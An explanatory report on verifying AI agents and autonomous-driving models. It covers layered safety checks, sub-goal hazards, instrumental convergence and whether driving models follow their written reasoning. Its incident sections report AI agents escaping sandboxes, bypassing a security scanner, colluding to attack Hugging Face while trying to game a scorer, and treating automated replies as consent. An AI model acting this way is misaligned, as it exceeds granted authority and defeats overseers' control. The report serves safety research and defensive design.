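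Their example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone who is resting. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours or go through a bathroom with the robot's cameras on. The operational layer then checks whether the robot may act in the current situation. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. While the robot moves, the functional layer stops it if a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports the problem to a higher layer so that the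 robot can get a new plan.

In an illustration by Bensalem and colleagues, the three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The chance that all three guarantees hold depends on how the layers' failures are related.

| Calculation | What it assumes | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) | Nothing about how the failures are related | At least 0.770 |
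| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | Independent failures | 0.787 |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | Later layers do better on plans that passed the earlier ones | 0.857 |

The first result is a lower bound because it assumes the worst case, in which no two layers fail on the same task and 23% of tasks therefore contain a failure. The last calculation uses the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second layer's success rate on the plans that passed the first, and so on. Its higher result depends on the user layer removing plans that would also have caused problems later.

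A weak layer limits the whole system. If worn sensors reduce the operational layer's figure to 0.75, the floor falls to 0.62. Raising both of the other layers to 0.99 brings the floor up only to 0.73.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The input values come from tests of other systems. For the operational layer, Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which leading language models missed about 12% of requests outside their permitted subject, and about 71% of disguised ones. They chose 0.90 because they assumed the robot would have a purpose-built checker instead of a language model. If that checker did as badly as the language models did on disguised requests, the floor would fall to about 0.16.

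The paper's two exact calculations also contradict each other. The second assumes that each pair of layers fails together on 2% of tasks and all three on 0.4%, which gives 0.826 instead of the first calculation's 0.857. They differ because the first uses a success rate of 0.94 for the second layer on approved plans, which would require the first two layers to fail together on 4.3% of tasks, not 2%. The paper also presents 0.830 as a lower bound, although its own exact result of 0.826 is smaller. The formula for that bound adds back the tasks on which two layers fail but doesn't correct for those on which all three do. The simple floor of 0.770 is below both exact results and doesn't depend on how often layers fail together.

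Getting better figures would be difficult. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply. Replacing the language model also means estimating all the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and describe their bounds as targets for certification, not certificates usable today.

They also worry that several layers may use the same language model, so that a single misunderstanding makes them all fail. In the calculations above, shared failures help, because the same number of failures affects fewer tasks. But shared failures do harm when designers rely on one layer to catch another's mistakes, as in the ISO rule for redundant components. If the user layer and the operational layer both misread "do not disturb", the operational layer won't catch the user layer's mistake.

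Even 0.857 is low for a robot that works all day. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing ten in a row without a broken guarantee is about 21%. A broken guarantee won't necessarily injure anyone, since the robot might enter the wrong room and find it empty. But these calculations don't estimate how often a broken guarantee leads to harm, which a care home would want to know.

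Assistants raise a further difficulty. Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least three separate stages, partly because a check of what the user has authorised must come before the agent observes anything. The assistant that moved the dentist appointment had no complete plan at that point. It decided to search for a passport only after the clinic's website required a date of birth. Under the proposal, a revised plan does go back for approval, but only after a lower layer has reported a problem, and a successful file search might not count as one. For an assistant like this, the first check would have to run again whenever the model adds a sub-goal, which is possible but would cause more delay and probably more interruptions.

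### Rules for the order of sub-tasks

Allegrini and colleagues divide the argument differently, by listing properties that a host agent's graph of sub-tasks and its execution should satisfy. Sixteen concern the host agent, and 14 cover a single sub-task from creation to completion, failure or cancellation.

They write the properties in temporal logic, which can express statements about every possible run of a system. For example,

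AG(start(*t*) → all sub-tasks that *t* depends on are complete)

means that in every run, at every moment, a sub-task starts only after everything it depends on has finished. AG stands for "always" in all possible runs. Another operator, AF, means that something eventually happens in all of them. With it, they can require that every request eventually receives a reply:

AG(request → AF reply)

Other properties allow a sub-task to start only if it is in the graph and the agent or tool that will carry it out has passed validation. A sub-task can count as complete only if it was in progress immediately before. Given a precise model of the assistant, software can search the model's possible runs for one that breaks a rule. Unlike a test, the search can cover runs that nobody has thought of.

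These rules would have caught some of the dentist assistant's behaviour. If the graph had contained only finding, cancelling and booking appointments, searching the user's files would have broken the rule against starting sub-tasks that aren't in the graph. But the rules mostly concern order and completion, not whether a sub-task is a good idea. A graph with "move Ana's call" as its last entry could satisfy all 30 properties. So could one that cancels the old appointment before booking a new one, unless someone had specified that the cancellation must wait for the new booking.

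Allegrini and colleagues assume that the module that validates agents and tools works correctly, though validation may be the hardest part of the problem for agents built on language models. They also leave to future work a method for automatically deriving a formal model from an assistant's code. Until that method exists, engineers could prove that a model obeys every rule while the real software does something else.

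Some of the properties conflict when read literally. In the example of an assistant that invests $1,000, suppose the risk calculation fails permanently. The investment depends on that calculation, so it cannot start. The host agent must start every sub-task before replying to the user, so it cannot reply, yet every request must eventually receive a reply. Each rule is sensible alone, but after such a failure the system cannot satisfy them all unless the host agent replaces the graph. One easy fix is to allow a reply that reports the failure, but an engineer would find the conflict only by considering the rules together.

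Similarly, an agent can get around its access restrictions even when every agent uses only the tools it is allowed to use. Allegrini and colleagues describe an agent without access to a sensitive tool that passes an innocent-sounding task to an agent with access. The second agent stays within its permissions, but the first has bypassed its restriction. More generally, steps that each look harmless can be harmful in combination. To catch the bypass, the system would have to record who made the original request and check the requester's permissions at every handover.

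## What happens when a system chooses its own sub-goals?

Assume-guarantee contracts and rules about the order of sub-tasks work only if someone writes the requirements before the system runs. For a fixed sub-goal, engineers can do this methodically with STPA, a common method of hazard analysis. They ask four questions about each action the system can perform: what happens if the system performs it when it shouldn't, doesn't perform it when it should, performs it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time? With the 15 driving decisions in Alpamayo's training data, that makes 60 questions for each kind of traffic situation. This is a lot of work, but engineers can do most of it before release and correct it later. The Cruise crash, for example, showed that pulling over needed another condition.

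There is no such list for sub-goals that a system sets itself. Nobody could have asked the four questions about the dentist assistant's passport search beforehand, because the assistant set that sub-goal only during the task. Engineers can still list the assistant's tools and consider the worst that each could do, but that list doesn't include what the assistant will try to do with them.

### Three ways a sub-goal can go wrong

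A system may choose a sub-goal that doesn't serve its overall goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that detected a missing computing resource. It began exploring other machines and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees, "without a good reason to do so".

A system can also choose a sub-goal that advances its task by forbidden means. While working on a problem, the same OpenAI model tried to get hold of private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model found a way past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Because copying a solution would have helped with the task, a test that checks only the final answer could reward this failure.

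Finally, a system can keep pursuing a sub-goal after it is no longer needed. Suppose a user wants an earlier dentist appointment, and the assistant sets up an hourly check for cancellations. The user then phones the clinic and gets an earlier slot. If the assistant has no rule for when to stop checking, it may swap that slot the next morning for an even earlier one that the user can't attend.

### Why different goals may lead to the same sub-goals

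Some self-set sub-goals may be predictable, which would give engineers ways to prepare for them besides limiting the tools. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves unless their designers counteracted this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called this tendency instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them whatever its designers had asked it to do.

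The core of the argument is simple. Let *A* be the set of things an agent can do now, and *B* the larger set it could do with more access, including everything in *A*. If *V* measures how well each option serves the agent's goal, then

max *V* over *B* ≥ max *V* over *A*

for every possible *V*, because the agent can always ignore the extra options. More access therefore never makes the best available result worse.

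But this doesn't show that the agent will seek access. Getting access takes effort, and for most tasks the benefit is small. Control of a clinic's whole database would let an assistant book any slot, but the ordinary booking page usually works well enough. The goal can also include limits. If *V* gives a very low value to any plan that breaks into a database, the agent gains nothing from the extra options a break-in would provide.

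Another objection is that the argument describes an ideal planner, whereas a trained model does what its training reinforced. Developers train models on tasks that last hours or days, so one might expect the models to learn to pass those tasks, not to gather power for the distant future. The argument also uses the same words for very different behaviour. Borrowing a password and taking over a power station both count as "gaining access", but evidence that models do the first is only weak evidence that they would do the second.

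The argument suggests that trouble is more likely when a task is impossible by permitted means. The best value over *A* is then close to zero, so even access that is hard to gain may look worthwhile. Several incidents in 2026 began with tasks of this kind.

### A post that OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. One evaluation used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for program code. Its test environment blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up when they were blocked. This model spent an hour looking for a gap, found one and published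 the result.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted one of those six entries.

OpenAI paused access to the model, changed its training and added monitoring that looks at whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. This test was limited to a small set of failures the company already knew about. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

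### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

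Each agent's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness in a program. The task creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

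Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weakness. But they expected the scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had done this, so they looked for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model analyse 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 records, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure in 66. It judged that about 60% of the agents mainly sought to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% solutions. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

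All three failures appear in this incident. The agents used forbidden means, and the check they were trying to get past didn't exist. Some agents also kept cooperating after cooperation had stopped serving its original purpose. One agent started the main message board to ask for help with its own impossible task. Later, agents risked or gave up their own tasks to gather information for the others. One that still had a very large computing budget hesitated, then concluded that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway.

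The 66 agents interested in credentials or infrastructure fit Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument fairly well, since such access could help with many tasks. The sacrifices are harder to fit, because both men's lists include self-protection. They may still be consistent with the argument if an agent protects itself only to finish its task, since an agent that expects to fail has little reason to protect itself. But neither list explains why such an agent would then help the others. An OpenAI researcher mentioned a simpler possibility, that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

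The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email manipulative. Out of about 1,300 agents, only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did.

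### Simulated attacks that nobody requested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then drew on earlier incidents to build simulations. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and counted how often it carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on). AISI published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

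These figures don't estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and no real system was involved. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra also received a summary of failed earlier attempts before it proposed an attack, so the test encouraged new approaches from the start. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The rates also depend partly on skill, since a weaker model may start an attack and fail to finish it, but AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned activity more often.

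Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether models leave their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The result was 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. The company acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what these results show.

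Both sets of results could be right, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of misbehavior but not another. Also, if the model is flagged half as often per task but people give it twice as many tasks, the number of incidents stays the same.

OpenAI then suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Punto Informatico, it did so because existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

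GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had tested a pre-release version on a simulated company network with no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective, and that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. It completed all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Because the agents were assigned to attack the network, the test measured their ability and not whether they would respect limits. Still, the test's designers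 could not have listed the agents' sub-goals in advance.

### Training, instructions or faulty tests?

Faulty tests partly explain what happened. Impossible tasks drove the agents towards Hugging Face. In July, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet and that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. A setup error in AISI's November test also gave the models more access than the researchers had intended. Such errors create opportunities, but they don't explain why an agent continues after recognising that something is out of scope. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks without knowing it, for example by asking for an afternoon appointment next week when the clinic has none.

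Unclear instructions better explain an incident at AISI itself. From 25 to 28 July, agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 such actions in 122 attempts, none of which succeeded. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledged not telling them what they must not do on the internet. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) adds that the prompt urged agents not to give up, and that some runs had the wrong instructions, which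 made the task seem unsolvable.

Clearer instructions have not been enough on their own. When AISI rewrote the September instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The instructions in the Hugging Face case had been clear from the start.

The remaining explanation is something the models learned. Training that rewards a model for passing a task can teach it to keep trying after a person would stop, and to attend to whatever decides the score. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to complete cyber tasks through out-of-scope or prohibited actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. But nobody has publicly traced the Hugging Face attack to particular training. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded that question,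 and METR has called for investigations into whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour, as The Decoder reports.

Models may also exceed their limits partly because they forget instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. A model that forgets an instruction needs a different remedy from one that remembers it but disregards it.

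In three of these cases, the agent also acted on text from a source that had no authority to approve the action. The contest's instructions could not overrule OpenAI's, other agents could not authorise an attack on Hugging Face, and an automated reply could not give AISI's consent. The agents could often state the limit but did not reliably track who could lift it, which seems to be a more specific problem than a general disregard for limits.

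### Scope and permissions

A written scope tells the model what it may do. Permissions, which software enforces, determine what it can do. The dentist assistant's user could set them like this:

| Tool | Without asking | Only after confirmation | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Find messages from the clinic | Write to the clinic | All other email |
| Calendar | Read next week's entries | Move the dentist entry | Change entries that involve other people |
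| Files | Nothing | Open a file that the user selects | Search all files |
| Browser | View the clinic's free slots | Cancel or book | Other websites |

With these settings, the assistant could not have searched for the passport or moved the call with Ana. It would have had to ask the user for the date of birth and wait for an answer before it could see the free slots. The main advantage of such a table over a list of hazards is that nobody needs to predict the assistant's sub-goals to write it.

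The permissions must also hold when the model tests them. OpenAI's long-running model found a gap in an hour. For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI is tightening internet access in its tests so that containment no longer depends on a model choosing not to test the limits. AISI also warns that isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping it.

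Narrow permissions don't prevent all three failures. They can block forbidden means, but an assistant can still waste an afternoon on a useless but permitted search. Making permissions expire helps with sub-goals that outlive their purpose. If permission to use the booking page ended when the user had an appointment, the assistant could no longer run its hourly check.

### Confirmation before irreversible steps

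Asking about every step would make an assistant tedious, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading. One way to decide is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the step, *L* is the loss if the assistant takes it anyway, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. With a 1% chance that a non-refundable €400 room is wrong, the expected loss is €4, which is worth a short question. With a 5% chance that a calendar entry is wrong and a €2 cost to correct it, the expected loss is 10 cents, and most users would prefer not to hear about it.

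However, nobody has seen a self-set sub-goal often enough to estimate its *p*. It is safer to decide from *L* alone and require confirmation for any step that could cause a large or permanent loss. This still requires some foresight, because undoing a step may not undo its effects. Someone can delete a post on GitHub in seconds, but OpenAI could not make the other contestants forget what they had read.

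The confirmation must also come from a person with the authority to give it. If the model asks a question and interprets the answer itself, it can mistake an automated reply for consent, as Astra did. A safer design has ordinary software hold the tool call until the user presses a button that the model can't press. The request should describe the consequences, for example, "The clinic allows one booking per patient, so I have to cancel Thursday before I can book Tuesday, and someone else may take Tuesday first." If the model only asks "Cancel Thursday's appointment?", the user may agree without realizing that they could end up with no appointment.

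### Training models to respect authorisation

Permissions and confirmations work better if the model rarely tries to bypass them. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate risk from misuse by people, and safeguards against misuse might not stop it. The company reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, gain excessive access or bypass controls (OpenAI).

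Astra's requests for permission in AISI's tests look like partial progress of this kind, since it did not always wait for an answer from someone entitled to give one. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out these independent findings, although OpenAI included them in the accompanying system card.

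Training is hard to rely on because developers mostly train and test against failures they have already seen. A score of 0.0% on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident is encouraging for similar situations. But even 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and they provide no evidence about temptations the test doesn't include. AISI describes finding new kinds of failure before they occur as an urgent and unsolved technical question. Until someone solves it, training can reduce how often an agent tests its permissions, but it can't replace those permissions.

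### Do reasoning VLAs bring the problem to cars?

A reasoning VLA has far fewer ways to act than an assistant. Whatever reasoning Alpamayo writes, it outputs a path and speed for the next few seconds. It can't search files or send messages. Engineers can therefore list hazards by movement, such as driving too fast, getting too close or stopping in the wrong place, even if the model describes its purpose in unexpected words.

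The three failures can still occur on a smaller scale. Suppose a VLA writes "move left to see past the lorry", which is not one of the decisions in its training data. This sub-goal is pointless if the lorry is about to turn off, and forbidden if the car has to cross a solid line. The car might also stay on the left after the lorry has gone, when the sub-goal no longer serves a purpose. The car replans about ten times a second, so an outdated sub-goal should disappear quickly. But the model's inputs include the car's recent motion, so a drift to the left might lead the model to keep moving the car left.

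Forbidden means may be the hardest of the three to handle, because good drivers sometimes break a rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van. A classical planner needs an explicit exception for this, while a VLA that imitates people may learn the exception from their driving, and may also learn to speed. The reward NVIDIA described for Alpamayo-R1 did not directly penalise breaking traffic laws.

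A carmaker could reintroduce the larger problem by connecting the driving model to other tools. Suppose a passenger tells an in-car assistant to reach the airport by nine, and the assistant can pay tolls, change the route and instruct the driving software. The assistant could form sub-goals that combine spending money with driving faster. Restricting what it can send to the driving software limits the damage. If it can send only a destination and a route, a bad sub-goal can take the car to the wrong terminal but can't make it run a red light.

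## Does the reasoning a system writes down explain what it does?

Before an unprotected left turn, a VLA such as Alpamayo might write "yield to the oncoming car". If that text determines what the car does next, an assessor can check the sub-goal by reading it. Similarly, a user who reads an assistant's plan to "look for a date of birth in the files" can object before it opens a passport scan. But if the model would have taken the same action whatever it wrote, approving the text doesn't make the action any safer.

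Stated reasoning explains a system's action only if it meets two conditions. The action must depend on the text, so that different text would have led to a different action. The text must also give the real causes of the action. If it says the car is waiting because of an oncoming car, the car must be waiting for that reason and not, say, because it was already slowing down.

Whether text and action agree is easier to check than either property. Software can compare the word "yield" with the shape of the trajectory, even while the car is driving, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes. But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement is necessary and not sufficient. They split a driving model's output into a scene description, a justification, a decision and a trajectory, and check five links. One is whether the description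 matches the camera images, and another is whether the trajectory carries out the decision. If *R*ᵢ is 1 when link *i* holds and 0 when it doesn't, the output passes only if

*R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅ = 1

Even a perfect check of whether the text matches the trajectory can't distinguish a model whose trajectory comes entirely from its text from one that picks a trajectory directly from the images and writes a matching explanation. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the text and see whether the trajectory changes with it.

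### Rewriting the model's reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment at KAIST in South Korea on four VLAs: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. Each model writes reasoning *c* about a scene *x* (which includes the images and the car's recent motion), then draws a trajectory *a* from a distribution *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*). Because the model still has the scene when it draws the trajectory, it can learn to ignore its own text.

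The researchers let each model write its reasoning, altered the text, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. In one kind of edit, another language model rewrote the decision, for example from nudging left around a stopped truck to nudging right. Other edits negated the decision, took one from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler, or deleted it. Since a model may react to any change of wording, the researchers also paraphrased the reasoning and subtracted that effect:

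effect = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

Here *D* is the average distance between two trajectories. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
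| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |

The first three rows cover 349 recorded driving events, and the ORION row covers 799 scenes from another dataset. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of reasoning text mattered more than its meaning. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, and even its largest response was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text made almost no difference, so the images were usually enough without it.

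The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 in this study had not gone through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the link between a model's written reasoning and its trajectory.

The effect of blanking the cameras is only a rough yardstick. Passing a truck on the other side might move the path by only a metre or two, so a shift of 0.64 metres could be a fair part of the manoeuvre. Changing "stop" to "continue" should have a much larger effect. Over the next 6.4 seconds, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 36 km/h will be on average about 18 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. Unless such edits were rare, an average shift of 0.64 metres means that they mostly had little effect on the model's path.

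Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in the unedited text with the side on which the trajectory ended. The two matched for AutoVLA in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from the other. They matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance. The measure may understate agreement for the Alpamayo models, because a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up on the left. But left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and the typical endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories were only one centimetre apart.

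AutoVLA's text therefore describes the car's direction well but has little effect on it. The text and the direction may both depend on something else, such as the navigation instruction. Alpamayo 1.5's text has more influence on the trajectory but poorly predicts which way the car will go. An assessor would prefer AutoVLA if they measured only agreement, but Alpamayo 1.5 if they measured only influence.

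### Does the text identify the real causes?

To test the second property, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object given as the reason in a model's text, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's text, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's, then ran the models again. The new text never referred to the missing object as if it were still present.

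That is encouraging, though text that merely described the scene would pass the same test. The trajectory also didn't always follow the new decision. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and don't report how often they occur.

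*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models can identify which objects matter. Suppose a car is driving through a green light, with a pedestrian standing beside the crossing and another car parked at the kerb. The light is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian doesn't affect its driving yet but would if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant.

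On 7,285 questions about distinctions like these, the best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason2, scored 70.6%. Guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although the scoring counted answers that the software couldn't read as wrong. Models that answered well did not drive noticeably better: the correlation between a model's score and its trajectory error was −0.1. (Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.)

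In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of four models with explanations that called for contradictory behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory never changed, and neither did OpenREAD's when it had camera images. One scene can't show how often this happens, but the finding is consistent with the KAIST result if the text changes the trajectory in some scenes and has no effect in many others.

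### Driving with no reasoning, or with nonsense

Ordinary driving may require little reasoning, so tests on it could make a system's written reasoning look less useful than it is. Wagner, Taş and colleagues therefore collected a thousand unusual scenarios, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather, for *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026). They scored each trajectory from 0 for a crash to 10 for one that resembled an expert's.

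Removing the reasoning made little difference even here. The average score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA. It fell from 3.91 to 3.85 for another model, OneVL. When the researchers increased the randomness of the Alpamayo models' writing until it became nonsense, the models still produced mostly sensible trajectories.

Wagner and colleagues also used a small language model to extract steering and acceleration actions from each text, and compared them with the trajectory. Text and trajectory matched completely in 14% of scenarios for Alpamayo 2, 16% for Alpamayo 1.5, 29% for AutoVLA and 39% for OneVL. Across all ten models, the rate of complete matches ranged from 3% to 50%.

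A complete match is a strict standard because all four actions must agree. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of the individual actions. If each matched independently, all four would agree about 10% of the time (0.56⁴), so a complete-match rate of 14% is not surprising. NVIDIA's scores of 62 to 75 for the decisions of Alpamayo 2 Super aren't comparable because they are based on separate labels rather than the written reasoning.

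OneVL is a good example of how written reasoning can match a car's actions without affecting them. It produces its actions from internal numerical reasoning, and a separate component writes the text. Yet that text matched the trajectory more than twice as often as the text from either Alpamayo model.

When the text and trajectory don't match, either could be the better plan. To test this, Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of vehicle motion to carry out the stated actions. This improved the average score of eight of the ten models. Where the scores differed, the stated actions scored better 86% of the time for AutoVLA, but only 46% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 38% for Alpamayo 2.

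For most models, then, an assessor could approve a sensible plan that the car doesn't follow. For Alpamayo, the assessor might reject a car for a poor explanation even though its driving was better than the explanation. These scores come from open-loop tests, but they correlated moderately (0.59) with results from a closed-loop simulator.

### An earlier test during training

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already found, by another method, a weak link between a model's written reasoning and its driving plans. Using about 50,000 driving samples, they trained versions of the same models with different information withheld. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's recent motion and navigation data lowered them a lot. A version with neither images nor reasoning planned as well as the full version or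 better.

Song and colleagues propose that the models learned a shortcut. A car's next few seconds usually resemble its last few, so a model can often predict the trajectory without interpreting the scene. On their account, the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Reinforcement learning did not substantially restore the connection between reasoning and plan.

Manalu and colleagues point out that this method, which compares separately trained models, shows whether learning to reason improves planning but not whether a particular model uses the reasoning it writes. The training examples may also have contributed to the problem, because GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after seeing the human driver's future path. However, NVIDIA designed its labelling to avoid this hindsight, and the later studies still found that Alpamayo's text and trajectory were only loosely connected.

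### Why might reasoning help if the car barely uses the text?

NVIDIA's results favour reasoning. With text reasoning, Alpamayo-R1 predicted human paths more accurately and left the drivable area less often in simulation. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), written partly by NVIDIA researchers, also reports an advantage. Its text-reasoning model had an average error of 1.65 metres, compared with 1.76 for a model without reasoning, and its planned path met another road user within five seconds in 0.9% of clips, compared with 2.2%. But the text-reasoning model had also learned from more than a hundred times as much driving data.

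These gains are compatible with the results of the editing experiments, because learning to write about causes may improve how a network interprets a scene even if the sentence it then writes adds little. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that written reasoning may be most useful during training. If so, a model that learned with text could drive about as well without it, as Wagner and colleagues observed with Alpamayo.

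Foutter and colleagues, one of whom also works at NVIDIA, checked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. On 200 samples, an annotator compared the text Alpamayo wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the trajectory even when the text stayed the same or got worse. NVIDIA had rewarded agreement between text and trajectory when it trained Alpamayo-R1, but such a reward leaves the intermediate steps of the explanation largely unchecked.

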